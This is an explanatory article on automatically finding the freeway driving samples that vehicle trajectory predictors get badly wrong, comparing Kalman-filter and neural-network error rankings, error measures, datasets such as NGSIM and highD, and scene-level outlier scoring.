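# Finding the freeway driving cases that trajectory predictors get wrong

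## Freeway recordings, trajectory predictors and three meanings of "critical"

Trajectory predictors are models that forecast where the vehicles around an automated car will be over the next few seconds. Researchers train and test them on recordings of real traffic. On freeways, the average error is small compared with the distance a car covers in that time, but a minority of the recorded situations produces errors far above the average. Researchers have developed ways to find those situations automatically, so that engineers can test a predictor on them or give them more weight in training. They call these situations "critical", but use the word in at least three senses.

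### What a predictor receives and returns

An automated car has to decide when to change lanes, overtake, or slow down to let another vehicle merge. The right choice depends on where other vehicles will be during the maneuver. Deo and Trivedi (2018) point out in *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* that path planners therefore need forecasts as an input. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 167 m in five seconds. A planner that used only current positions would steer toward gaps that may have closed by then.

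Deo and Trivedi's predictor is a typical example of the freeway task. It receives the recent x and y coordinates of a target vehicle and its neighbors, which are all the vehicles up to 90 feet (27 m) ahead or behind in the target's lane and the lanes on either side. The origin is the target's position at the moment of prediction, and the axes run along and across the road, so the same model works on any stretch of freeway. The predictor outputs a probability distribution over the target's position at each time step of the next five seconds. It thus estimates P(Y|X), the probability of future motion Y given observed motion X.

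The forecast has to be a distribution because drivers in the same traffic do different things. Someone closing fast on a slower car will either brake or change lanes, and three seconds of history may not be enough to tell which. Deo and Trivedi use six maneuver classes: keeping the lane, moving left or moving right, each combined with normal driving or braking. Their model gives each class a probability and its own forecast. Other predictors return a few candidate trajectories, or only one. The simplest baseline in Deo and Trivedi's comparison assumes that the target keeps its current velocity.

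### The recordings

Three sets of recordings come up often. The oldest comes from the US Federal Highway Administration's Next Generation Simulation program (NGSIM), which collected it for traffic simulators rather than automated cars. Cameras on tall buildings filmed two Californian freeways, and software used the video to locate each vehicle every tenth of a second. The agency's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) describes a morning rush hour in Los Angeles in June 2005, and its *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) describes an afternoon in Emeryville, near San Francisco, two months earlier. Both recordings start as congestion builds and continue into full congestion.

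Even the number of vehicles in NGSIM is uncertain. In *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008) count 5,648 trajectories on I-80 and 6,101 on US-101, a total of 11,749. In *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) give 9,206 vehicles for the two sites together. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting also found the recorded speeds too noisy to use without smoothing.

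Krajewski and colleagues recorded the highD dataset in 2017 and 2018 with a camera drone that hovered beside highways around Cologne. From above, vehicles do not hide one another, and each pixel covers about 10 cm of road. The drone flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 AM and 5 PM, so no search of highD can find cases that depend on rain or darkness.

The traffic also differs. No vehicle in NGSIM averages more than 75 km/h, while speeds in highD cluster around 80 km/h for trucks and 120 km/h for cars. Trucks make up 3% of the vehicles in NGSIM and 23% in highD. NGSIM has 0.45 lane changes per vehicle and highD has 0.10, so a predictor trained on highD learns mostly from vehicles that stay in their lane.

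The same institute at RWTH Aachen University made the exiD recordings, using the same drone method at places where traffic joins and leaves the German Autobahn. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025), one of the studies that use both highD and exiD, reports that exiD has 92 video sequences from seven interchanges. The frame rate is 25 Hz, according to *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025). Four of the seven sites have no speed limit, according to *exiD (LevelX)*, part of the documentation for Tactics2D, a software library for replaying traffic data. The library's developers also mapped the lane changes and found sharp increases near entrances and exits. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses highD for regular driving on straight road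 and exiD for merging and diverging.

| Recording | Sites | Camera | Rate | Road length | Duration | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM US-101 | 1 | 8, on a building | 10 Hz | 640 m | 45 min | 6,101 |
| NGSIM I-80 | 1 | 7, on a building | 10 Hz | 500 m | 45 min | 5,648 |
| highD | 6 | drone | 25 Hz | about 420 m | 16.5 h | about 110,500 |
| exiD | 7 | drone | 25 Hz | about 420 m | about 16 h | 69,172 |

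Larger recordings now exist. *I-24 MOTION* (Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of 276 pole-mounted cameras along 6.75 km of freeway near Nashville. Its first data release includes about 600,000 vehicles.

### From tracks to samples

A track in these recordings is the sequence of one vehicle's positions from the frame in which it enters the picture to the frame in which it leaves. Deo and Trivedi cut the NGSIM tracks into eight-second windows. The predictor receives the first three seconds and forecasts the other five, and the evaluator compares the forecast with what the vehicle did. At 10 Hz, each window has about 30 observed positions and 50 future ones, but Deo and Trivedi keep only every second position to make the model simpler. Ding and Zhao (2024), in *Critical Example Mining for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction using Flow-based Generative Models*, use the same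 three and five seconds. A sample is one target vehicle in one window, and a scene is one window with all the vehicles considered in it.

The predictor's input must not contain any information from the last five seconds. A method that searches a recording for difficult samples can use that information because the future is already recorded, and some methods use it heavily.

The windows can overlap, which affects every later count. A vehicle in highD stays in view for a median of 13.6 seconds, so an eight-second window can start anywhere in the first 5.6 seconds. If the window moves forward one frame at a time, that vehicle yields about 140 samples, each almost identical to the next. The average vehicle in NGSIM is in view for over a minute, based on totals from Krajewski and colleagues, and could yield several hundred samples. One odd maneuver can then account for many of the highest-ranked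 samples, and many samples may come from only a few events. Overlap is also a reason to split training and test data by vehicle, as Deo and Trivedi do when they set aside a quarter of the trajectories for testing.

Tracks shorter than eight seconds produce no sample. This excludes cars driving faster than about 190 km/h, which cross the 420 m of road in less time than that. On an Autobahn without a speed limit, these include some of the drivers most worth studying.

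### Measuring the error

Write $y_{i,k}$ for the recorded position of the target in sample $i$ at future time step $k$, and $\hat{y}_{i,k}$ for the predicted one. With $K$ time steps in the forecast, the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) of the sample are

$$\mathrm{ADE}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat{y}_{i,k}-y_{i,k}\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE}_i = \lVert \hat{y}_{i,K}-y_{i,K}\rVert$$

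where the double bars mean straight-line distance. Suppose a forecast is off by 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4.5 m at the five one-second marks. Its ADE over those marks is 2.2 m and its FDE is 4.5 m. For a whole dataset, researchers report the mean of these values over all samples.

The root mean square error (RMSE) pools the $N$ samples of a dataset at one time step and squares the distances before averaging:

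$$\mathrm{RMSE}_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{y}_{i,k}-y_{i,k}\rVert^2}$$

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares errors before averaging them, which gives large errors more weight than a plain average does. In Deo and Trivedi's 2018 comparison on NGSIM, the constant-velocity baseline had an RMSE of 0.73 m after one second and 6.68 m after five. Their best model by this measure had RMSEs of 0.61 m and 4.37 m.

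All three measures ignore the direction of an error. A 3.5 m error gets the same score whether it is across the road, which puts the predicted car in the wrong lane, or along the road, where it is less than a car length.

Another difficulty is that several futures may be plausible. Deo and Trivedi give the example of a driver about to overtake on either the left or the right. A predictor that averages the two possibilities forecasts that the car will accelerate in its own lane. RMSE favors that forecast, even though it may be the least likely outcome. This may have affected their own results. The version of their model with six maneuver classes had a higher RMSE at five seconds than the version with a single forecast (4.52 m against 4.37 m), although it assigned more probability to what the drivers did. They attribute part of the difference to misclassified maneuvers.

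The common remedy is to let the predictor offer $M$ forecasts, $\hat{y}^{(1)}$ to $\hat{y}^{(M)}$, and to score only the best of them:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_i = \min_{m}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat{y}^{(m)}_{i,k}-y_{i,k}\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_i = \min_{m}\lVert \hat{y}^{(m)}_{i,K}-y_{i,K}\rVert$$

Some evaluators use a slightly different convention, picking the forecast with the best end point and reporting both figures for it. Both versions are lenient because a predictor gets full credit for including the right future among its candidates, even if it rated that future the least likely. A car on the road cannot pick the best candidate in hindsight. A sample with a large ADE for a single forecast can have a small minADE when the predictor makes six forecasts.

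### The long tail behind the average

Ding and Zhao plotted the error distributions of three predictors on a subset of NGSIM. Two came from Deo and Trivedi's paper, and the third, RA-GAT, was a graph-based model that Ding and Zhao had helped to develop. All three histograms had a long tail, with small errors on about 80% of the samples and errors far above the dataset average on the remaining 20% or so. The 80/20 split is a reading of a continuous curve from one set of recordings, so the exact share may not hold for freeway traffic in general.

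An invented example shows why this matters for the usual scores. Of 100 samples, 80 have an error of 1 m and 20 have an error of 8 m, so the mean error is 2.4 m. Halving the error on the easy samples alone lowers the mean to 2.0 m, and so does reducing the error on the difficult samples alone from 8 m to 6 m. Only the second change improves predictions of neighboring vehicles in the situations where they were badly wrong.

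RMSE would differ between the two (3.6 m against 2.8 m), because in this example the 20 difficult samples account for over 90% of the squared error. But it would not show which samples those were or what the drivers in them were doing. Finding that out requires scoring each sample and examining the highest-ranked ones, which depend on what the score is meant to measure.

### Rare, hard and dangerous

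A rare sample is one whose motion is uncommon in the recordings. Ding and Zhao give the example of a car leaving the freeway at high speed, which their measure of unusual observed motion identified but their measure of difficulty did not. Rarity depends on the dataset. A car cruising at 120 km/h would be very unusual in NGSIM but is very common in highD.

A hard sample is one on which predictors make large errors. In a cancelled lane change, for example, another of Ding and Zhao's cases, a car drifts toward the next lane and then returns to its own. If the three observed seconds end during the drift, they look much like the start of a completed lane change, so forecasting one is reasonable but wrong. Whether a sample is hard depends on both the predictor and the error measure.

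In a dangerous sample, vehicles come close to a collision. Tailgating is the clearest example on a freeway. A car following 10 m behind another at 120 km/h is only 0.3 seconds behind it, so the driver has almost no time to react if the car in front brakes. But tailgating is not necessarily rare, and while both cars keep a steady speed in a straight line, the constant-velocity baseline will forecast them almost perfectly.

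A single event can be all three, as when a driver in fast, dense traffic brakes hard without warning. But a method designed to find one property may miss the others, and "critical" can refer to different properties in different papers. Krajewski and colleagues use it to mean dangerous. They label a maneuver in highD "critical" when the time to collision or the time gap to the vehicle ahead is low, and report that tailgating and risky lane changes account for most such cases. Ding and Zhao's "critical examples" are samples with high prediction error, which they approach through rarity and hardness, two properties they say earlier work had not explicitly separated.

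The older term "corner case" has no agreed definition either. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022), a taxonomy of corner cases in trajectory data, lists several. Some researchers mean an unusual combination of individually normal conditions. Others mean any input on which the model behaves incorrectly, or one on which it is undecided. In active learning, where a model helps to select its own training data, a corner case is whatever example would teach the model most. By that definition, a trajectory stops being a corner case once the model has trained on it, even if it records dangerous driving such as tailgating.

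Rösch and colleagues define a corner case as "a highly relevant but mostly very rare and anomalous trajectory". The key word is "relevant", and they say that relevance depends above all on the task. In their example, a pedestrian stops in the middle of the road to tie her shoes. Her trajectory is valuable for training a model of pedestrian motion wherever the nearest car is, but for safety it matters a great deal when the car is close and hardly at all when it is far away. They add a third perspective, compliance with traffic rules, under which a smooth trajectory can be a corner case because it runs through a red light. Making relevance depend on the task seems right, but it means that someone has to choose the task before using the definition to rank trajectories.

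The taxonomy has 31 categories, arranged by where the problem arose and what data an observer needs to detect it. Tailgating, for example, is classified under the driver's risk tolerance. Detecting it requires the trajectories of at least two road users, while a burst tire can show up in just one. Rösch and colleagues acknowledge that many events fit several categories and that the cause often cannot be determined from trajectories. One category covers recording faults, such as noise or a tracker losing a vehicle. These faults can make a trajectory look like a corner case when the vehicle may have done nothing unusual.

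## Ranking samples by the error of a predictor

The most direct way to find hard samples is to run a predictor over a recording and see where it fails. Nobody has to label anything by hand. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference predictor and give it the observed three seconds of every sample.
2. Compare each forecast with the five seconds that followed, and compute one error per sample, for example the FDE.
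3. Sort the samples by that error, largest first.
4. Keep the top few percent. The mining ratio sets how many.

A mining ratio of 5% keeps 100 of 2,000 samples. Sorting the samples and applying the cutoff are mechanical, so the outcome depends on the choice of predictor and error measure.

The error measure can determine whether a sample is selected. After a cancelled lane change, a car may be back in the middle of its old lane when the five seconds end. A forecast of straight driving then has a final displacement error (FDE) close to zero, although it was wrong for most of that time. The average displacement error (ADE) is higher because it includes the car's positions during the detour. The choice of predictor matters more than the choice of error measure, and researchers disagree about which predictor to use.

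### A constant-velocity filter as the reference

*On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues, 2021) measures the difficulty of a sample by the displacement error of a Kalman filter. A Kalman filter estimates the state of a moving object from noisy measurements, and the version used for this purpose usually assumes that the object keeps its velocity. A large error means that extending the past motion in a straight line was not good enough and that the sample needs a more elaborate predictor.

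Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset*, wrote out such a filter for freeway data. Its state consists of the vehicle's position and velocity along each of two axes. The filter works through 15 observed positions, 0.2 seconds apart. At each one it moves its estimated position forward by velocity times elapsed time, measures the gap between that position and the recorded one, and corrects both position and velocity by a fraction of the gap. The fraction depends on how uncertain the filter is about its own estimate compared with the measurement. After the last observation it has nothing left to compare, so it only repeats the forward step, 25 times. The forecast for time $t$ is

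$$\hat{y}(t)=\hat{p}_0+\hat{v}_0\,t$$

where $\hat{p}_0$ and $\hat{v}_0$ are the estimated position and velocity at the moment of prediction.

Computing the velocity from all 15 positions reduces the forecast's drift compared with the simpler method of using only the last two. If each position is typically off by 10 cm, a velocity computed from two positions 0.2 seconds apart is typically off by 0.7 m/s. At that error, the forecast drifts by 3.5 m after five seconds, about the width of a lane.

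"Constant velocity" is a loose description, because the filter allows for accelerations. It treats them as random noise with an average of zero, and the user has to choose the size of that noise. Mercat and colleagues found two published filters with the same name but different results, neither described in enough detail to reproduce. Two groups that rank samples by Kalman error may therefore produce somewhat different lists. Mercat and colleagues fitted their own settings to NGSIM. On more than 1.5 million overlapping test samples, their filter had a mean FDE of 4.99 m and an RMSE of 6.70 m at five seconds, and 71% of its forecasts ended more than 2 m from the recorded position.

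A crude filter is useful as a reference only if its failures help identify the cases that better predictors get wrong. Some evidence from freeway data suggests that they do. Ding and Zhao ranked 2,000 NGSIM samples by the error of a constant-velocity Kalman filter, then ran their graph-based network, RA-GAT, on the highest-ranked ones.

| Samples kept | RMSE of RA-GAT at 5 s | Change from all samples |
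|---|---|---|
| All | 4.50 m | |
| Top 20% by Kalman error | 6.68 m | +48.5% |
| Top 15% | 7.01 m | +55.9% |
| Top 10% | 7.83 m | +74.2% |
| Top 5% | 8.93 m | +98.7% |
| Random 5% | 4.30 m | −4.3% |

The network's error rises steadily as the selection gets stricter, and it roughly doubles for the top 5% of samples. This is a good result for a filter that takes very little computation and uses no information about neighboring vehicles. However, the top 5% is only 100 samples, and the comparison doesn't include stricter selections.

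### Why braking outranks lane changes

A car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and, just after the moment of prediction, starts to brake at 3 m/s². It keeps braking for five seconds. The filter places it 150 m ahead. It actually covers 112.5 m, so the final error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3\cdot 5^2 = 37.5\ \text{m}$$

A second car keeps its speed and completes a lane change in the same five seconds. The filter predicts its position along the road correctly but misses its lateral position by one lane width, about 3.5 m. Both maneuvers matter to surrounding traffic, but the braking car's FDE is nearly 11 times as large. The ratio is only a little smaller for ADE, which is about 12.5 m for the braking car and 1.75 m for the car changing lanes.

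An unpredicted deceleration of 0.28 m/s² over five seconds produces a final error of 3.5 m, the same as an unpredicted lane change. It slows the car by only 5 km/h, which a driver can do by easing off the accelerator. Speed changes of this size are common in congested traffic, so a ranking by displacement error will put many of them above a perfectly executed lane change.

Mercat and colleagues found the same imbalance by a different method, with most of the error in NGSIM coming from speed. They had their filter produce six forecasts instead of one, with varied speeds and headings, and searched for the amount of variation that worked best on NGSIM. The best variation was 10% in speed and zero degrees in heading, so all six forecasts went straight on at different speeds. The share of samples in which every forecast ended more than 2 m away fell to 30%. They reported 44% for Deo and Trivedi's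 model, although its six forecasts cover maneuvers that include lane changes.

City data show a similar pattern. *CDKFormer* (Lian, Zhang and Li, 2025) scored samples from Argoverse 2, a large collection of urban driving, by combining a trained network's average displacement error with the rarity of the vehicle's endpoint. Of the top 10%, 73% went straight. They differed from the bottom 10% mainly in how much their speed varied during the observed period, with an average standard deviation of 1.10 m/s against 0.05 m/s. Because the score includes rarity, error alone might select a different share, but the 73% makes it unlikely that high-error samples are mainly turns.

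*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024), a software framework that runs several predictors on several datasets, measures "Kalman difficulty" by the final displacement error (FDE) of a Kalman filter because this error responds to speed. The framework also sorts trajectories by shape, such as "straight" or "left-turn", but that puts cars that brake hard or accelerate in the same "straight" group as cars that do neither, and Kalman difficulty separates them. On a freeway, ranking by displacement error finds the braking cases but places lane changes low in the list.

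One remedy is to rank twice. The evaluator splits the final error of each sample into a part along the road and a part across it,

$$e^{\mathrm{lon}}_i=\left|\hat{y}^{\mathrm{lon}}_{i,K}-y^{\mathrm{lon}}_{i,K}\right|,\qquad e^{\mathrm{lat}}_i=\left|\hat{y}^{\mathrm{lat}}_{i,K}-y^{\mathrm{lat}}_{i,K}\right|$$

and keeps the top of each list. The braking car then leads the longitudinal list and the lane-changing car has a place near the top of the lateral one. This needs axes that follow the road. On the straight sections in highD they come for free, while on the curved ramps in exiD the evaluator first has to convert positions into distances along and across the lane.

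A lateral ranking with a constant-velocity filter and a mining ratio of 5% could return little more than ordinary lane changes. Vehicles in highD average 0.10 lane changes each and stay in view for about 13.6 seconds, so a rough calculation suggests that about 4% of eight-second samples have a lane change in the forecast period. To find unusual lane changes, the evaluator would need a much smaller mining ratio or a reference predictor that already predicts ordinary ones well.

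Another option is to keep a single list and divide each part of the error by its typical size. If errors are typically 6 m along the road and 0.5 m across it (invented figures), the braking car scores 6.3 and the lane-changing car scores 7. This also gives much more weight to small lateral errors in the recording. Makansi and colleagues and Feng and colleagues use the undivided distance, so their rankings still favor errors in speed.

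### A trained network as the reference

In *FEND*, a study of how to improve predictions on hard samples, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the filter with a trained network. They ran an existing network on the test data and took the samples with the largest FDEs, in five nested subsets from the top 1% to the top 5%. They reasoned that an advanced predictor's errors better reflect how hard a sample is for networks to model.

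A sample that is hard for the filter may be easy for a network. For example, a car may already be braking at 3 m/s² when the observed three seconds end, because a truck ahead has slowed down. The filter still misses by tens of meters because it cannot project the deceleration forward. A network receives both the car's track, which shows the deceleration, and the truck's track, so it may forecast most of what follows.

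In the opposite case, a car closes in on a slower one, and the network predicts that it will brake gently at 1 m/s². Instead, the driver moves to the next lane without slowing down. The network is wrong by 12.5 m along the road and 3.5 m across it, about 13 m in all. The filter, which predicted that the car would keep its speed and lane, is wrong by only 3.5 m. A developer who searched only the few percent of samples with the largest filter errors would probably never see this one, although it shows a specific mistake in what the network has learned.

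Rankings by a network's error are sensitive to details of the setup that barely affect the average error. Wang and colleagues found one such detail in the network they took from Makansi and colleagues. On nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving in which each forecast step lasts half a second, the network was trained to forecast six steps but tested on eight. Testing on six steps changed the mean minFDE from 0.32 m to 0.34 m, but changed the mean for the network's own worst 1% from 3.09 m to 4.63 m. Anyone who compares tail figures between papers has to check such details first.

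### A tail set that changes during training

The scenes that a network predicts badly change as it trains. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (Park, Surana and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces GALTraj, a method that recomputes the list of these scenes at every epoch, or pass through the training data. GALTraj uses the listed scenes as templates for synthetic scenes, which it adds to the training data.

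The network first trains in the normal way for two-thirds of the planned epochs. Early in training it fails on almost everything, so its errors say more about the network than about the samples. From then on, GALTraj compares each vehicle's minADE over six forecasts with a fixed threshold $\tau$, and a scene joins the tail set if any road user in it exceeds the threshold:

$$\mathcal{D}^{\text{tail}}_{e}=\Big\{S \;:\; \max_{n\in S}\ \mathrm{minADE}_{6}(n,e)>\tau\Big\}$$

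Here $S$ is a scene, $n$ a road user in it and $e$ the epoch. The selection adds almost no computation, because training computes these errors anyway, but generating the new scenes increases the time per epoch by up to 36%.

A fixed mining ratio always selects the same number of samples, even when the predictor is so accurate that its worst 5% are no longer hard in any useful sense. A threshold lets the set shrink as the predictor improves. Park and colleagues report that their set never exceeded 5% of the training data and declined as training converged. But someone has to choose $\tau$, and a value that suits one dataset may select nearly everything or nearly nothing in another.

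The set also serves a narrower purpose than a ranking by Wang and colleagues' method. The training program uses it to choose which samples to train on next. The set is a poor guide to which samples in the recording are hard, because the network produces the scores on the same samples it trains on.

### Why the network should not score its own training data

A network can lower its error on a training sample without learning anything that applies to other traffic, because it has enough parameters to fit the individual vehicles in its training data, including the unusual ones. If the same network then ranks that data by error, some of the most difficult samples will rank low.

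In *TrACT*, Zhang, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli (2024) show how much a sample's error at the end of training can leave out. They recorded the minFDE of every nuScenes training sample after each epoch, then sorted the samples by both the error after the last epoch and the variance of the error over all epochs.

| | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|
| Low final error | easy | trained |
| High final error | hard | confusing |

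The network's error stayed small on the "easy" samples, fell little on the "hard" ones, and kept fluctuating on the "confusing" ones. The "trained" samples matter here because the network was bad at them early on and good at them by the end, so a ranking by final error groups them with the easy ones. The error history shows that they were harder to learn, but only tests on samples outside the training data can show whether the network found a general rule or memorized the answers.

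Results from GALTraj support the same conclusion. On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, another large collection of urban driving, the method cut the error on the hardest 1% by 69% in training scenes but by 29% in validation scenes, so some of the improvement evidently did not carry over.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking only test samples. But the test data are usually a small part of a recording, and someone who is looking for rare events would like to search all of it. Cross-fitting makes that possible. The evaluator divides the recording into two parts, A and B, trains one network on A and uses it to score B, then trains a second network on B and uses it to score A. Every sample now has a score from a network that never trained on it. With $k$ parts the score of sample $i$ in part $j$ is

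$$s_i=\mathrm{FDE}\big(f^{(-j)}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the observed motion, $y_i$ the recorded future and $f^{(-j)}$ a network trained on everything except part $j$. Five parts mean five training runs, each on 80% of the data. Two parts are cheaper, but each network then learns from only half of the recording and may fail on samples that a network with all the data would handle.

Because the windows overlap, dividing the samples at random would put some of the same positions in both parts. Dividing by vehicle also leaks data. A vehicle in part B can appear as a neighbor in a training sample from part A, and if that sample starts a few seconds later than the vehicle's own sample in part B, its observed period contains some of the positions that the network will have to forecast. The safest division is by time, with a gap between blocks, or by whole video sequences, of which exiD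 has 92.

Merging the scores also takes care because the networks differ. If one is worse overall, the part of the recording it scores will supply too many of the top-ranked samples. Taking the top 5% of each part separately fixes this, but it also hides a real difference between the parts if only one contains the rush hour. Building the parts from large blocks, with similar traffic in each part, reduces this problem.

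None of this is necessary with the Kalman filter. Mercat and colleagues' version has at most a few dozen fitted parameters, which describe noise levels and starting values. These are too few to memorize individual vehicles, so the filter can score an entire recording in one pass.

### How far the references disagree

Makansi et al. and Wang et al. evaluated the same network, a variant of the graph-based predictor Trajectron++, on the same ETH-UCY pedestrian recordings. Makansi et al. chose their subsets by the error of the Kalman filter, while Wang et al. chose theirs by the error of the network itself. The table gives the network's mean minFDE on each subset.

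| Subset | Chosen by Kalman error | Chosen by the network's own error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.87 m | 2.54 m |
| Top 2% | 1.13 m | 2.07 m |
| Top 3% | 1.07 m | 1.81 m |
| All samples | 0.32 m | 0.32 m |

The network's mean error on its own worst 1% of samples is 2.54 m, the highest possible for any 1% of the data. A random 1% would have a mean error of about 0.32 m, and the mean for the filter's top 1% is about a quarter of the way from there to 2.54 m.

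In the Kalman column, the network unexpectedly has a lower mean error on the top 1% of samples than on the top 2%, which includes them. The samples in the second percent must therefore have a mean error of about 1.39 m, compared with 0.87 m for the top 1%. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in their supplement, where the filter's top 1% had a lower mean FDE than its top 2% to 5%. They conclude that one cannot tell from Kalman errors how hard a sample is for a neural network.

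That conclusion goes too far, because on the same figures the filter's top 1% is still almost three times as hard for the network as the average sample. The filter finds difficult samples, but its ranking at the very top is unreliable. Part of the disagreement may also come from the error measure, since the filter makes a single forecast while the network's minFDE counts only the best of 20 forecasts.

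Vehicles may differ from pedestrians in this respect. On nuScenes, vehicle errors were in the expected order, with a minFDE of 1.02 m for the filter's top 1% and 0.88 m for its top 2%, although the mismatch in forecast length that Wang and colleagues found may distort these figures. On NGSIM, RA-GAT's error rose with each narrower subset, down to the filter's top 5%. One plausible reason for closer agreement on freeways is that a network that does little more than extrapolate will tend to fail where extrapolation fails. Mercat and colleagues retrained a network from Deo and Trivedi's study that uses only the target's own track, and at five seconds it missed by more than 2 m in 71% of samples, the same share as the filter. As predictors make better use of the surrounding traffic, the two rankings will probably agree less.

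For a freeway recording, the filter is a reasonable first pass at a mining ratio of 5% or more. At lower ratios, its ranking shouldn't be relied on much unless it has been checked against a network.

### Whose failures should count?

Ding and Zhao object to any ranking that uses the errors or uncertainty of the predictor under study, because the resulting list is specific to that predictor. They want samples that are difficult for any predictor and that a researcher can identify before choosing one. In practice, the worst 5% of samples changes with each new version of the network, and even two training runs of the same network from different random starting points are unlikely to produce exactly the same list.

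The Kalman filter is itself a predictor, though Ding and Zhao accept it as a neutral baseline because it is not one of the predictors they test. Its list contains the samples that violate its assumption of constant velocity, and the braking example shows how strongly that assumption shapes the result. The filter's real advantage is that its list stays the same as long as its settings do.

Park and colleagues take the opposite view, because Kalman errors need not match those of the network being improved, and a small cluster of unusual trajectories need not be difficult for that network either. A developer has to fix the failures of the model that will go into the car. On ETH-UCY, the network's mean error was 0.87 m on the 1% of samples with the largest Kalman errors, but 2.54 m on some other samples in the same data.

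The reply is convincing for that developer. A list of another predictor's failures is less directly useful to them, and it matters little that their own list expires with the model if making a new one takes a single pass over the recording. The reply is much less convincing when several teams will share the list or when the list is supposed to outlive the current model. It fails when the subset is used to decide which of several predictors is best, because the predictor that chose the samples is at a disadvantage on cases selected for its own large errors.

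The two sides disagree less if the evaluator stores the errors of several predictors, including the filter, for every sample. If only one network fails on a sample, its developer can probably fix the problem. If every predictor fails, a different network is unlikely to help, and the next step is to check the recording. Either the driver did something that could not be foreseen from the three observed seconds, or the recorded positions are wrong.

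## Scoring whole traffic scenes by prediction error

A displacement error describes the forecast for one vehicle, but an automated car has to plan around all of its neighbors at once. Some awkward situations also involve more than one vehicle, as when a driver drifts toward the lane line and the driver behind brakes. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026) looked for such situations in the NGSIM recording of US-101 by giving each scene a single score. They also compared the scores with measures of collision danger, which they say earlier work on prediction error seldom did.

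### Seven vehicles, 25 moments

Each scene lasts five seconds and includes a central car and up to six neighbors: the vehicles ahead and behind in the car's own lane and in the lanes on either side. Lyu and colleagues discard a scene if any vehicle stands still throughout, or if a recorded position jumps by more than 10 m between frames. At ten frames per second, a 10 m jump would mean a speed of 360 km/h, so the jump rule removes only gross tracking errors. The two rules leave 28,982 scenes.

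The predictor is a Transformer, a type of neural network that relates every part of its input to every other part. It receives the first 2.5 seconds of a scene and forecasts positions and speeds for the remaining 2.5 seconds, which is half the usual forecast length on NGSIM. Its mean ADE is 1.28 m and its mean FDE is 1.59 m, compared with 1.95 m and 2.19 m for an older recurrent network.

These averages suggest that the network's forecasts are already off by about 1 m at the start, before any driver has had time to do something surprising. The error ends at only 1.24 times its average, whereas an error that grew steadily from zero would end at about twice its average. Deo and Trivedi's constant-velocity baseline had an RMSE of only 0.73 m after a full second. Part of the error that Lyu and colleagues measure is therefore probably the network's own imprecision, though they report no constant-velocity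 baseline for comparison.

For vehicle $a$ at future moment $t$, they add the position error in meters to half the speed error in meters per second:

$$e_{a,t}=\lVert \hat{p}_{a,t}-p_{a,t}\rVert+0.5\,\lvert \hat{v}_{a,t}-v_{a,t}\rvert$$

A forecast that is off by 2 m and 1 m/s therefore scores 2.5. Each scene has 175 of these errors, or residuals, one for each of seven vehicles at each of 25 moments.

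### Why the maximum catches a brief swerve

Lyu and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the residuals to one number: the maximum, the mean, the 95th percentile and the mean of the $k$ largest. Two invented scenes show how much the choice matters. In scene A, one driver swerves for half a second, producing five residuals of 4.0, and the other 170 are 0.5. Scene B is stop-and-go traffic in which all 175 residuals are 0.8.

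| Scene score | A: brief swerve | B: stop-and-go |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 95th percentile | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Mean of the 10 largest | 2.25 | 0.8 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The mean ranks the uneventful scene first because 170 small residuals dilute five large ones. The 95th percentile does not reflect the swerve at all, because it does not depend on how large the nine or so largest of the 175 values are. A single vehicle can therefore behave very strangely for most of a second without changing it.

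The maximum reflects the full error from the swerve, but it would also reflect the full error from one badly tracked position in one frame. It tends to be higher in crowded scenes, since seven vehicles offer more chances of a large residual than three. Although the network takes neighboring vehicles into account when forecasting, the maximum comes from one vehicle at one moment, so when two drivers react to each other, the second driver's error adds nothing to the scene's score.

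### Finding outliers with random cuts

The scene scores then go into an Isolation Forest, a method for finding outliers in unlabeled data. It splits the data at a random point between the lowest and highest values, then repeats this within each part until every value is alone. An outlier usually takes few splits to isolate, because a wide gap separates it from the other values and a random split is likely to land there. The method builds many of these sequences of splits, called trees, and averages the number of splits each value needed.

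When each item is a single number, the expected count has an exact formula, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*. Every gap $g$ between two neighboring values adds one term to the expected number of cuts for a value $x$:

$$C(x)=\sum_{g}\frac{w_g}{d_g(x)}$$

Here $w_g$ is the width of the gap and $d_g(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its far end. A wide gap right next to $x$ adds 1, and a narrow gap far away adds almost nothing.

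Applied to five scene scores, the formula gives:

| Scene score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cuts | 2.50 | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.83 | 1.38 |

The score of 10 takes the fewest cuts to isolate, as it should. The score of 1 takes the next fewest, even though it belongs to the scene that the network predicted best, because values at either end of the range have neighbors on only one side. An Isolation Forest can therefore flag some exceptionally predictable scenes along with the unpredictable ones.

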